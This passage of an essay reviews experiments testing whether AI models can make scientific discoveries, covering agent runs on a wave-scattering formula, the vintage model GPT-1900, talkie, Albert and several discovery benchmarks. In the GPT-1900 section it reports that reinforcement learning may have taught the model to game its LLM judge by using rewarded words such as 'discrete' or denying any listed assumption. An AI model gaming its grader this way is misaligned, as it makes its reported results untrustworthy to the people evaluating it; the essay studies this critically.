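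Each agent had a program that calculated the exact strength for any permitted set of frequencies. The difficulty is that different polynomials apply in different regions of frequency space, just as $|x-y|$ equals $x-y$ on one side of a boundary and $y-x$ on the other. A complete answer has to cover all the regions and any number of waves:

$$A_n = \omega_1\omega_2\, i\,2^{n-1} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S|}\,\max\bigl(0,\ \beta^2 - W_S\bigr)^{n-3}.$$

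Here $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the frequencies of the first two waves, and $\beta$ is the smaller of $|\omega_1|$ and $|\omega_2|$. The sum runs over every subset $S$ of the other waves, where $|S|$ is the number of waves in it and $W_S$ is the total of their squared frequencies. The maximum replaces negative values with zero, so terms appear or disappear at the boundaries between regions.

Zhou and colleagues ran six agent configurations once with each of three prompts. The first prompt included a true hint that the answer is a different polynomial in each region, but it didn't include the boundaries or the coefficients. The second included a false hint that a single ratio of polynomials works everywhere. The third had no hint.

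| Prompt | Complete formula | Incomplete version of the sum | Correct in one region only | Rejected the hint but found no formula | Wrong or nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hint | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No hint | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| False hint | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.8 at two settings, OpenAI's Codex 5.5 and a system called Fugu Ultra all succeeded with the true hint and failed without it. If the choice between these two prompts had made no difference, all four successes would have come from the true-hint runs one time in 16. This suggests that the hint helped, but the prompts also gave different advice on testing. The true-hint prompt asked for tests in different regions, while the no-hint prompt asked for tests with widely separated frequencies. The operator also told Fugu Ultra to finish up after 83 minutes of its no-hint run, which may have kept it from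 finding the answer.

The agents without a hint mostly discovered its content themselves. They typically found the formula for one region, found frequencies where it failed, and realised that the formula must change from region to region, but they couldn't work out the complete formula. Claude at its "max" setting tried a formula that passed 227 of 233 random tests, decided that the remaining cases needed separate treatment, and reported only the simple formula for one region. The true hint may have helped mainly by assuring the agents that a piecewise polynomial was the right kind of answer. A similar assurance would have greatly helped Einstein and Grossmann, who had the right curvature tensor and gave it up.

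No agent given the false hint found a complete formula, but neither did any agent without a hint, so these counts don't show that the false hint made finding one harder. Four of the six agents still reached correct partial results that contradicted the hint. Others kept fitting ratios of polynomials after exact calculations had ruled them out.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the problem, without a hint, to two teams of three agents, and both teams found the complete formula. But the researchers had designed the teams after studying how the single agents failed, and a team could stop only after passing tests that targeted the cases the single agents had missed. The stopping rule therefore relied on hindsight, even though the prompt revealed nothing about the formula. The teams also did more work. The Codex 5.5 team made 379 tool calls, compared with 52 for the single Codex 5.5 agent.

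The pass mark matters as much as the prompt in this study. Only 4 of the 18 single-agent runs produced the complete formula, but 15 found a correct formula for at least one region. Examiners who chose the criterion after reading the answers could have reported a success rate of either 22% or 83%.

### Fairer questions and fairer marking

Testers can withhold some help by mixing the important problem with others. If a prompt contains 16 open problems and only one leads to relativity, the model has to supply the 4 bits of information that a single-problem prompt would have given away. The other problems should come from the same period. In a 1900 lecture, for example, Lord Kelvin named two "clouds" over physics, one about the aether and one about the theory of heat. But people remember that lecture because those problems led to relativity and quantum theory, so choosing it also relies on hindsight.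 A fixed rule would be better, such as taking every problem raised in the presidential addresses of certain scientific societies over five years. However, a model might do good work on a different problem and fail the test.

False hints are a useful control. If a model questions the conservation of energy after a false hint that it's wrong as readily as it questions absolute time after a true one, its success with absolute time depends heavily on the prompt. This control can detect a dependence on hints but can't remove it.

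Another remedy is to have people who don't know the target write the prompts. Asking an informed writer to be careful may not be enough, at least when the writer is a language model. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was told to write a story without revealing its secret word, "lighthouse". It wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens, and a guesser got the word in the first round.

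In the original work on water waves, the researchers wrote their prompts without knowing the answer. They offered a guess that held in one region, asked the agent to relax its assumptions, and then wrote, "For the failed case, try to guess the formula". They knew the formula had failed because a calculation disagreed with it. For relativity, anyone able to write a physics prompt already knows the theory, so testers would have to take their wording from documents of the time.

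Blind marking has the same weakness. Testers could rewrite the model's answer in a standard style and mix it with Lorentz's theory and other rivals, but any physicist would recognise Einstein's. Blind marking should work better for an obscure target, though the markers may still disagree. In Mao's study, two human annotators marked the same 90 items without knowing which system had written each question. Their agreement was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two leading AI models agreed with each other at 0.60, but each agreed with the professional annotators at only 0.21, so agreement between AI judges is poor evidence that either is right.

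Fixing the criteria beforehand would help with this. For special relativity, testers could require the correct transformations and a statement that no observer's time is the true one. They should also fix the exact wording. When Mao replaced the names of the judge's categories with neutral codes but kept the definitions, the judge's agreement with its own earlier marks fell to 0.57, compared with over 0.9 when it simply repeated the task. Strict criteria could, however, reject a theory that is as good as Einstein's but built differently, which the revised Einstein test would accept.

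Finally, testers should score every output and report the total, alongside the score of a system with no insight. Mao's control filled a template with the findings of randomly chosen papers, and the judge still marked 11% of the resulting questions as answered by later research. A language model asked directly for good questions scored 15%, only four percentage points higher.

A test could fairly let a model make a thousand attempts and score only the one it submits, provided that the model itself chooses which one, since a scientist can also have a thousand bad ideas and one good one. The water-wave agents could choose because a program checked any formula they proposed. Choosing would be harder for a model working on special relativity, because no experiment in 1905 could distinguish Einstein's theory from Lorentz's.

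## What have models trained only on old text discovered?

As of early December 2026, models trained only on old text have discovered nothing. The most serious attempt is GPT-1900, also called Machina Mirabilis, by Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher who publishes models as mhla. It produced a few sentences that come close to the idea of a light quantum, but it failed far more often.

Hla chose four targets: Planck's explanation of the radiation from hot bodies (1900), Einstein's explanation of the photoelectric effect (1905), special relativity (1905) and general relativity (1915).

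### How Hla trained the model

The base model was trained on 22 billion tokens of old books and newspapers. Hla continued its pretraining on about 290 million tokens of physics texts, which is 1.3% as much text but about four times the amount from Royal Society papers used for TypewriterLM. A stricter version, limited to physics from before 1900, was trained on the physics texts five times, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

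Hla then used 32,489 question-and-answer pairs to train the model to converse. According to the card for this stage, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, he removed strong opinions and political positions to keep the model focused on science.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. GPT-1900 read experimental results that conflict with nineteenth-century physics and tried to explain them, and a modern LLM judge scored the explanations. mhla's model card names the algorithm as REINFORCE. In its usual form, it changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by

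$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the judge's score, $b$ a typical score and $\eta$ the size of the step. An answer that scores above $b$ becomes more likely, and one that scores below it becomes less likely.

This rule can only reward ideas that the model writes down, so the model has to generate "light comes in portions" by chance at least once before training can make the idea common. The rule also makes the whole answer more likely, including any phrases that raised the judge's score for the wrong reason.

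The card also mentions a "coherence curriculum", which suggests that Hla rewarded readable prose first and correct physics later. A model this small would probably need such a curriculum.

It is less clear how much the training problems overlapped with the test. The card lists the photoelectric effect, radiation from hot bodies and radioactive decay as topics the model must reason about, and the first two are also targets. Hla kept a separate set of evaluation problems, but if the training problems described the same experiments in different words, the judge's rewards could have taught the model the idea of the quantum directly.

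### The photoelectric prompt

In 1887, Heinrich Hertz came across the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Philipp Lenard found in 1902 that brighter light knocks out more electrons but doesn't make them leave the metal faster, as it should if light is a wave. Electrons also start to appear almost at once, even in very faint light. At a millionth of a watt per square metre, a wave would need about a year to deliver enough energy to an area the size of an atom to free one electron.

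Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light of frequency $\nu$ carries its energy in portions of size $h\nu$, and that an electron absorbs a whole portion or none. If an electron needs energy $\varphi$ to escape from the metal, the fastest ones leave with

$$K_{\max} = h\nu - \varphi.$$

For zinc, $\varphi$ is about 4.3 electronvolts (a unit of energy convenient for single electrons). Ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 250 nanometres comes in portions of 5.0 electronvolts, which leaves the electron with 0.7 electronvolts. Violet light comes in portions of about 3.1 electronvolts, so it frees no electrons however bright it is.

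Hla's prompt gave the model seven observations about the effect and four assumptions of classical physics. The model had to explain why the observations conflicted with the assumptions. The right answer was Einstein's idea that light delivers its energy in separate portions.

Hla considers this an easier task than Einstein's, and the history strongly supports him. The prompt identified the photoelectric effect as the thing to explain. It also listed the assumptions for the model to question, which is a large hint when the false one is among them. Einstein had less to go on, since Robert Millikan's measurements confirming that the electrons' energy rises linearly with the light's frequency came about ten years later.

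Einstein also got to the light quantum by a different route, and the photoelectric effect appears only near the end of his paper, as one of several applications. His main argument was about entropy, a measure of how many arrangements a system can have. Take $n$ particles moving independently in a box of volume $V_0$. The chance of finding all of them in a smaller part $V$ at the same moment is $(V/V_0)^n$, which corresponds to a difference in entropy of

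$$\Delta S = k\,n \ln\frac{V}{V_0}.$$

Einstein then took the formula for radiation that works at high frequencies and calculated the same difference for light of frequency $\nu$ and total energy $E$. He got

$$\Delta S = k\,\frac{E}{h\nu}\ln\frac{V}{V_0}.$$

The two expressions match if $n = E/h\nu$, so in this respect the light behaves like a gas of independent particles, each with energy $h\nu$. (Einstein wrote the constant differently; these are modern symbols.) Nobody had asked him to compare light with a gas. A model that made this comparison unprompted would have come much closer to what Einstein did than one that rejects an assumption from a list of four.

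### What GPT-1900 answered

Zhang Jiaxin's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?") (张, 2026) summarises Philip Ball's *Nature* feature on these experiments. The best answer it reports is that light breaks up into a great many independent pulses, which Zhang considers close to the idea of the light quantum.

The model's answer is close to Einstein's idea, but the resemblance may be accidental. In the 1890s the physicist George Stokes proposed that X-rays were a long series of independent pulses in the aether, one for each charged particle that hit the target. His theory was well known in English physics, so it was very probably covered in the model's training data, which consisted of physics texts up to 1904. The model could therefore have applied Stokes's theory to ordinary light, which would still be mildly creative. But a pulse in the aether spreads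 out as it travels, so like any other wave it would have difficulty delivering all its energy to one electron. The pulses, as reported, also lack the link between energy and frequency, which is the part of Einstein's idea that can be used to make predictions.

According to Zhang, Hla tested the model on general relativity by giving it the elevator thought experiment, in which a person inside a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. Einstein's step in 1907 was to think of comparing the two, so the prompt supplied most of the equivalence principle and left the model only to draw the conclusion. Even a perfect answer would only match Einstein's 1907 insight, which came eight years before he completed the theory.

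The conclusions one can draw from the box are real physics, though, and testers could ask for them. If a box of width $L$ accelerates upwards at $g$, a ray of light that enters horizontally takes a time $L/c$ to cross it, and in that time the floor rises by an extra

$$\frac{1}{2}\,g\left(\frac{L}{c}\right)^2.$$

To someone inside, the light seems to fall by that amount, which for a box three metres wide is about $5\times10^{-16}$ metres, less than the width of a proton. If gravity and acceleration are equivalent, gravity must bend light too. A model that reached this conclusion by itself from the description of the box would have shown that it could apply the principle as well as state it.

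The model failed in most cases. According to Zhang, it produced plausible language about physics without grasping how the phenomena were related, and mostly imitated the wording of historical texts.

The model might answer correctly about radiation from hot bodies by recalling Planck's formula, which the extra physics texts could include. The photoelectric effect and the two theories of relativity are better tests, although the standard base model's training data includes later text.

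### The scores

The published score, for the version called Contradiction RL v6, is 0.58. mhla's card doesn't list the maximum, so it isn't clear how good this is. If the maximum is 1, the score looks respectable, even though the model reportedly mostly failed. The judge may have given a lot of partial credit.

The score is also likely to be a little too high. The card describes it as the peak of the evaluation, reached at training step 385, and the highest of several measurements tends to be one that luck pushed up. If ten saved copies of a model were equally good and luck varied each score with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best score would be about 0.08 too high on average. The usual remedy is to choose the copy on one set of problems and report its score on another.

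The same applies to the choice between whole training runs. mhla's *GPT-1900 Drafts* lists 15 further versions trained with reinforcement learning, all last updated between 26 February and 19 March 2026. Six of them have "discovery" in their names and four are later attempts at the contradiction training. According to the v6 card, another version, v11, is the best. Hla filed v12 among the drafts, so the last round of changes apparently didn't help.

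Hla knew what the model was supposed to find while he was choosing among recipes. If he kept a recipe because its model's output mentioned quanta, his choice was partly responsible for that result. Trying many recipes is still reasonable, and it is good that he published the ones he discarded.

### How Hla reads the result

Hla thinks the model was probably imitating the language of physics without a consistent understanding of the subject, and that training had probably taught it to score well with the judge without understanding more.

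Before post-training, the model had favored classical terms over the ones that later physics required. This is evidence against large leaks of later text into its training data. It also means that the model's tendency towards quanta came from the prompts or from post-training, which a modern judge had shaped.

The REINFORCE rule makes it plausible that the model would game the judge. A judge that knows about light quanta may reward words like "discrete" wherever they appear, and the model could learn to score well by denying one of the listed assumptions, regardless of the experiment.

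Hla reworded the prompts, removed the classical assumptions to test whether the model needed them listed, and added irrelevant ones to test whether it would deny any assumption it was given. These were the right controls, and Hla still thought imitation was the likelier explanation.

Follow-up questions would test more directly whether a model is only imitating. A model that actually used the idea that light comes in separate portions should predict that doubling the brightness doubles the number of electrons and leaves their speed unchanged. It should also describe light the same way when asked about radiation from a hot oven. GPT-1900 has little room for this kind of reasoning because its prompt and answer together can't exceed 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words.

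A different experiment gives some idea of what a missing picture looks like when researchers can measure it. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues gave a model many simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws, as Zhang reports. They hoped it would arrive at the law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance:

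$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The model learned something about orbits, but the force law it learned was different for different solar systems, and wrong in a different way each time. It worked from simulated orbits and was not a vintage language model, so the answer could not have leaked through an editor's preface, and lenient grading could not have inflated the result. It still failed to find the one rule that covered all the cases. Hla makes much the same complaint about GPT-1900, but he could judge it only by its prose.

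### What talkie can do beyond 1930

Levine and colleagues said they wanted to run discovery tests on talkie, their much larger model with a 1930 cutoff, but the experiments they published in April 2026 were of two other kinds.

In the first, Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from before and after the cutoff, taken from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". They measured how badly talkie predicted each description, in bits per byte, and averaged the results by decade. The average rises after 1930, most steeply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off.

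The researchers present this as an early step towards testing whether a model can forecast, and hope to learn how much larger models improve. For now it is hard to separate a model's forecasting ability from its unfamiliarity with new words. A sentence about Sputnik is difficult for talkie partly because nobody had launched a satellite by 1930 and partly because "Sputnik" is an unfamiliar string of letters. The levelling-off is consistent with this, because if the score measured how much the world had changed since 1930, events of the 2000s should be harder to predict than those of the 1960s.

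The steepest rise also comes rather late, two decades after the cutoff. This could be because the 1930s resembled the 1920s, or later text may have leaked into the training data. Talkie knows some details of the Second World War, and Zhang reports that the 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly.

Even a clean version of this experiment wouldn't show discovery, because the researchers wrote out the event and the model only had to assign it a probability. Scoring pairs of statements that differ in a single detail would come a bit closer. For instance, testers could check whether GPT-1900 assigns a higher probability to a sentence in which starlight near the sun bends by 1.7 arcseconds or to the same sentence with 0.87. This would cancel out most of the effect of vocabulary, but the model would still be choosing between two answers that somebody else had thought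 of.

In the second experiment, the Python test, vintage models learned from a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. Levine and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. They took the problems from HumanEval, an OpenAI test that describes in English what each short function should do.

This is a generous way to score. A model that gets a problem right once in a hundred tries, on average, has a

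$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

chance of receiving credit for it. The vintage models still did far worse than their modern twins, but they improved slowly and steadily as they got bigger.

The most interesting success was talkie's decoder for a letter-shifting cipher. The cipher moves every letter five places along the alphabet. If $x$ is a letter's position from 0 to 25, the code and its inverse are

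$$E(x) = (x + 5) \bmod 26, \qquad D(x) = (x - 5) \bmod 26,$$

where "mod 26" means that counting starts again at *a* after *z*. Levine and colleagues think that talkie's change from plus to minus suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

It may well do, but the whole change is one character, and Talkie could have found it by luck in a hundred attempts. Julius Caesar used this cipher, and schoolbooks had been teaching subtraction as the reverse of addition for centuries before 1930, so Talkie was applying an old idea in a notation it had never seen.

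This is still better evidence of reaching beyond the training data than anything in the physics experiments. Any documents from the 1940s or 1950s that leaked into the training data can't have contained Python, and a computer marked the answers, so the scores didn't depend on persuading a judge. But the task only tests a modest form of derivation. The prompt stated the problem in English and supplied the notation and the encoder, so the model didn't have to propose a principle or notice that something needed explaining.

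### Recognising an answer and writing one

*Chronologic* (September 2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, suggests that talkie would do poorly on a demanding discovery test. Talkie's base version did, however, do best in every category when models were scored on the probabilities they assigned to possible answers. It was trained on period text, so it tended to give period answers higher probabilities.

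A second comparison, which appears to have scored what the models wrote, gave very different results. The table shows some of them, and higher numbers are better.

| Model | Filling in missing text | Knowledge | Authenticity to human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base version | 1.5 | 20.3 | 32.6 |
| talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 22.6 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 98.2 | 27.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 94.4 | 24.0 |

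Talkie's writing seemed more authentic than that of the modern models, but its knowledge score was less than a quarter of theirs. Hla suspected roughly the same pattern in GPT-1900, a convincing period style with little substance. The modern models scored higher on knowledge partly because they are far larger and had time to reason before answering.

The gap affects how testers should interpret small signs of promise. A vintage model might assign a fairly high probability to a sentence from Einstein's 1905 paper and still be unable to write anything like it. Discovery tests require a model to write such material itself, over several pages.

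### Models that haven't had a discovery test

The other vintage models, including TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B, seem to have no published discovery tests. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes growing interest in such models among behavioural scientists, who want to study how people of another period thought. They need a model typical of its time, which is almost the opposite of what researchers need for a discovery test.

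GPT-1905 would be the natural model for repeating Hla's experiment, because giving it the same physics training and prompts as GPT-1900 would show whether five more years of physics makes any difference. So far it exists only as a base model, which continues a text and can't hold a conversation. The sample code in its model card, *GPT-1905*, has it continue from the words "The luminiferous aether".

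Unbounded Labs trained a newer model, BART, on English text from before 1931. Daily News' *Unbounded Labs Releases Bart, a 2.82B Parameter Vintage LLM* describes the aim as finding out whether a model can have original scientific ideas without modern training data. Unbounded Labs also built tests that don't penalise a model for lacking modern knowledge, including a version of a well-known set of arithmetic problems. The results published with the model are benchmark scores. Unbounded Labs' archive, *BART Experiments*, covers 39 training runs, including the dead ends, so readers can see how much selection went into the final model.

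BART may be most useful for showing how little such a model can cost to train. It has 2.82 billion parameters, which makes it about the size of GPT-1900, and Daily News puts its training cost at about $807, for five days on one graphics card. At that price, training a model for each yearly cutoff needed to test for general relativity, from the end of 1906 to the end of 1914, would cost a little over $7,000. Collecting and cleaning the text would cost far more than the computing. Models this small would almost certainly fail at every cutoff, but the series would test the procedure before anyone spent serious money on it.

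### A model trained on old measurements

The clearest success with a model limited to past knowledge comes from one that was not trained on text. In *Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data*, Alexander, Bradley and colleagues (2026) built Albert, a system that writes theories of particle physics in a formal language. Each sequence of tokens lists a theory's symmetries, particles and interactions, and a grammar rules out sequences that make no sense. They trained a small network of 25 million parameters using only data from the Large Electron–Positron Collider, which ran near Geneva from 1989 to 2000.

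That collider's beams didn't have enough energy to produce a top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. Albert nevertheless arrived at the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, and inferred that the theory requires a top quark with a mass of $178.9 \pm 5.0$ GeV (a proton's mass is just under 1 GeV). The measured value is about 173 GeV, a little over one standard error lower.

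This is possible because quantum theory lets a particle affect measurements even when there is too little energy to create it. The top quark slightly changes the relation between the masses of two other particles, the W and the Z. The main part of the change is

$$\Delta\rho \approx \frac{3\,G_F\,m_t^2}{8\sqrt{2}\,\pi^2},$$

where $m_t$ is the top quark's mass and $G_F$ measures the strength of the weak nuclear force. For a mass of 173 GeV this comes to about 0.9%, which is large enough to detect in precise measurements. Because the effect grows with the square of the mass, the measurements can be turned around to estimate the mass.

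Unlike GPT-1900, Albert produced a complete theory and a number that somebody could check, but it had a good deal of help. The top quark was already an old prediction, and physicists had used data from the same collider to estimate its mass before an American laboratory found it in 1995. Physicists who already knew the Standard Model also designed the formal language that Albert writes in, so the very large space it searched included the right kind of theory. In 1905, by contrast, nobody had a formal language that could express "there is no absolute time".

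## Can current models reach results published after their own cutoff?

Current models can often reach part of a result published after their cutoff if someone gives them the right question and some of the right materials. In these tests, they have usually reached the next step in an existing line of work, and never a new principle.

The tests follow Wolf's suggestion of using discoveries from after a current model's cutoff. Testers give the model the problem that a later paper started from and compare its answer with the paper's. The model can be far stronger than any trained on old text alone, but the period between its cutoff and the test is short. Testers can only use what a field published in that period. Each new model also has a later cutoff and may have been trained on the papers used to test earlier ones.

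The dates are also easy to get wrong. Researchers often post a preprint or give a talk months before a paper's official publication date, and the idea may get into a model's training data that way.

An older version of this design comes from literature-based discovery, the search for useful links between papers that nobody has connected. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Don Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, in 1986 after noticing that some papers linked fish oil to thinner blood and others linked thick blood to the syndrome. According to *MOOSE-Chem* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues showed in 2019 that a simple statistical model of words, built from 3.3 million abstracts, could recommend materials years before their discovery.

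### Combining ideas already in print

Yang and colleagues gave language models a similar task in chemistry. They collected 51 papers, nearly all from *Nature*, *Science* and their sister journals, and chemistry PhD students split each one into a research background, a few inspirations and a hypothesis. The working assumption was that most chemistry hypotheses have the form

$$h = f(b, i_1, \dots, i_k),$$

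where $b$ is the background and each $i$ is a piece of knowledge that nobody had connected with it. In chemistry, $k$ is usually between one and three.

Yang and colleagues' system, MOOSE-Chem, receives the background and a collection of up to 3,000 chemistry papers. It goes through the titles and abstracts 15 at a time, picks three that might help, and tries several ways of combining each with the background. It then revises and ranks the hypotheses, and repeats the process for up to three rounds. They report that it recovered the main innovation of many of the 51 papers.

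This study separates its papers from the models' training data by date much more strictly than most later studies do. The training data ended in December 2023, and the papers went online only in 2024. A conference talk in 2023 could still have revealed some of the findings.

The task gives the model a lot of help, though. Yang and colleagues wrote a stricter version of each background because an insightful question can hint at the direction of the answer. The annotators also checked that the background and inspirations roughly led to the hypothesis, so every target hypothesis was by design a combination of known things. Yang and colleagues compare this to inventing backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, by combining multi-layer networks with the chain rule from calculus. Even someone who had identified both might need several attempts to combine them.

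He-Yueya and colleagues turned the combining step into a benchmark of about 17,000 cases. For each case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read a finished paper, picked two earlier papers whose ideas the finished paper had combined, and described the combination. The model under test gets summaries of the two earlier papers and must predict the finished paper's insight. Gemini 3 Pro then scores the prediction from 1 to 10. A score of 3–4 means the right topic without the insight, 5–6 means partial overlap, and 7–8 means a strong match.

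The small Chinese model Qwen3-4B averaged 4.75, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.65 and Gemini 3 Pro 4.43. Gemini 3 Pro came last even though it graded its own predictions. He-Yueya and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on 10,335 older papers about language processing, rewarding predictions that resembled the real insight, and its average rose to 5.97. The trained model also improved in physics and biology, and two PhD students found its predictions closer to the real insights. But 5.97 is still in the range where a prediction misses at least one core mechanism.

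This benchmark doesn't really test whether models can reach results published after their knowledge cutoffs. Its July 2023 dividing line separates the papers used for extra training from the test papers. All three models came out in 2025, so their pretraining data could easily have included test papers from 2023 and 2024. He-Yueya and colleagues also dated papers by their latest update on the preprint server arXiv, so a paper first posted in 2021 and revised in late 2023 may count as new. Still, the low scores suggest that the models weren't reproducing the papers from memory.

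The two parent papers are a large hint. A field with a thousand relevant papers contains 499,500 possible pairs, so naming the right pair supplies about 19 bits of information. The target may also be small, because the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Flash allowed it to pick a technique or design choice instead of the paper's main idea.

### Agents that run their own experiments

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI agents a harder task, which required evidence as well as an idea. The agents received the research question and experimental set-up from each of three papers from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, but not the findings, and had no internet access. Du and Chung had divided each paper into 10 to 12 findings beforehand, and an agent's report earned credit for a finding only if it included experiments that supported that finding.

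The Station system puts six agents in a shared environment where they run experiments and publish papers for one another. A supervising agent makes each of the others stick to a chosen direction for at least 60 rounds. Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, against 14–21% for two rival systems.

| Target | What the question reveals | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
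| Planning in a network that plays a box-pushing game | The network may form plans that guide its moves | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure in a language model's outputs | The structure may be low-rank, meaning that a few patterns nearly reproduce it | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | Remembering more items may compete with remembering them for longer | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |

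Some of this success comes from hints in the question. In the language-model task, the question already suggests that the outputs are approximately low-rank, and every system recovered at least 86% of the findings that add little to that idea. Station recovered 93% of the findings that relations between contexts carry over to new continuations, while no other system recovered more than 14%. Even Station recovered only 18.5% of the findings on using those relations to predict or generate text.

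The dates are the study's weak point. The models' cutoffs range from January 2025 to January 2026. The planning paper appeared in April 2025, so Du and Chung concede that some of the models may have been trained on it. The other two papers come from ICLR 2026, but the conference posts submissions online for open review the autumn before, so they were probably public before the latest cutoff too. Chung also co-wrote the planning paper, which makes it harder to keep hindsight out of the set-up. Memory of the papers can't fully explain the results, because AI Scientist-v2 ran on the same three models and did badly, but it could still have helped an agent decide where to look.

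Better evidence comes from two further tasks that had no paper to rediscover. One was about subliminal learning, in which a model with a preference for cats writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picks up the preference. The agents varied the size of the small add-on matrices that this training adjusts, and found that the preference transferred best at an intermediate size. Todd Nief and colleagues reported the same pattern in mid-2026, after the cutoffs of all the agents' models.

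Lawrence Feng then showed that the pattern disappears with a well-chosen learning rate and enough data. The agents and the human researchers had apparently reached the same result independently, but it was partly an artefact of their settings. Matching a later paper is evidence that a model can do what researchers do, including making the same mistakes.

The agents also found something that Du and Chung believe is new. When the matrices were large and the transfer failed, training only the early layers of the network restored it, raising the preference for cats from about 4% to 30%. But Du and Chung ran this task once and searched the output by hand for findings that were new or matched recent work. It isn't clear how many dull or wrong findings the agents also produced.

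### Fitting the data without explaining it

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can both predict the data and explain a puzzle. Its 26 tasks were built with scientists from six fields. In one task, two models of a fusion reactor agree on how well it holds its energy but differ by a factor of two on how much power it produces, and the agent has to run simulations to find out why.

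Each agent had four hours and one graphics card per task. Geng and colleagues ran the agent's proposed mechanism as a program to test how well it predicted new data. Two AI judges then checked the mechanism against the field's basic assumptions and 306 questions about what a good explanation should reveal.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions satisfied | Tasks failing a basic assumption (of 26) |
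|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 |
| Human scientists' work so far | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 |

The best agents nearly matched people at prediction but were far behind on insight. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because many of the questions came from the human research, which presumably took far longer than four hours. It is also generous to them in one way, because the judges could run new simulations to draw out insights that an agent had never stated. When the judges counted only insights that the agent had stated and tested itself, Claude Fable 5.1's score dropped from 42.4% to 22.7%. A fusion expert rated its reactor submission above the others but thought it was closer to a master's student's work than to a researcher's.

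Geng and colleagues also gave the model more help by putting the insight questions in the prompt. This raised the insight part of Claude Fable 5.1's overall score by 32.5 percentage points on a neuroscience task and by 15.8 on the fusion task. They point out that a scientist facing a new puzzle doesn't have a list of such questions.

The source papers were blocked from the agents' web searches, but Geng and colleagues don't rule out that those papers were in the models' pretraining data. All seven models date from 2026, and some of the source research is from 2025. EurekaBench is therefore better evidence about research ability than about reaching results published after a model's cutoff. Any exposure to the papers should have helped the agents, so their low insight scores are still informative.

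### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

The best-known case of an AI system reaching an unpublished result dates from February 2025. José Penadés, Tiago Dias da Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread from cell to cell much as viruses do. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell but not the tail it needs to get its DNA into another cell, so it takes a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria.

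A phage tail usually fits only certain bacteria, yet identical cf-PICIs kept turning up in different species. After years of work, the group found by experiment that cf-PICI shells can attach to tails from phages that infect different species, and so enter whatever bacteria those tails fit. Before publishing this, they put the question to Google's co-scientist, which ranked the same explanation first of five after about two days.

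The dispute is over how much of the answer was already in print. The title of the group's 2023 paper states that these elements steal phage tails to spread, and New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the system had received this paper. When the researchers wrote it, they believed that a shell could take a tail only from a phage in the same cell. They later found that shells also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The system may have reached the answer partly because it did not apply the same-cell restriction that the researchers had taken for granted. Penadés accepted that all the pieces had already been published separately, and credited the system with putting them together.

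That description seems fair. The system had the information that the elements steal tails and that tails determine which bacteria a particle can enter, and the question included the fact that the elements appear in many species. The remaining step is short, but specialists had missed it for some time, so a suggestion like this would have been useful. The case is weak evidence of how often the system succeeds. It is a single example that became famous because it worked, and Penadés and Costa later co-wrote Google's *Nature* paper on the system.

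### Facts seen only once

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how much a model can discover. It starts from monofacts, which are facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If each of $N$ documents states one fact, the monofact rate $\hat\mu$ is the number of monofacts divided by $N$.

The share of documents that state a fact found in no other document gives an estimate of how much the data leaves out. Suppose 200 of 1,000 documents state such a fact. By a rule that I. J. Good published in 1953, the next document has about a 20% chance of containing a fact that none of the first 1,000 did. In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used the rule to show that a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often statements really occur, must produce falsehoods at roughly that rate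 or higher. About 20% of the model's output consists of statements that aren't in its training data, and under their assumptions almost all such statements are false.

Uzunoglu and colleagues change one assumption by supposing that some unseen statements form a frontier, where the data makes each statement plausible without settling whether it is true. Each has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true, and a discovery is a frontier statement that is true.

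It follows that discoveries come with errors. For statements on the frontier,

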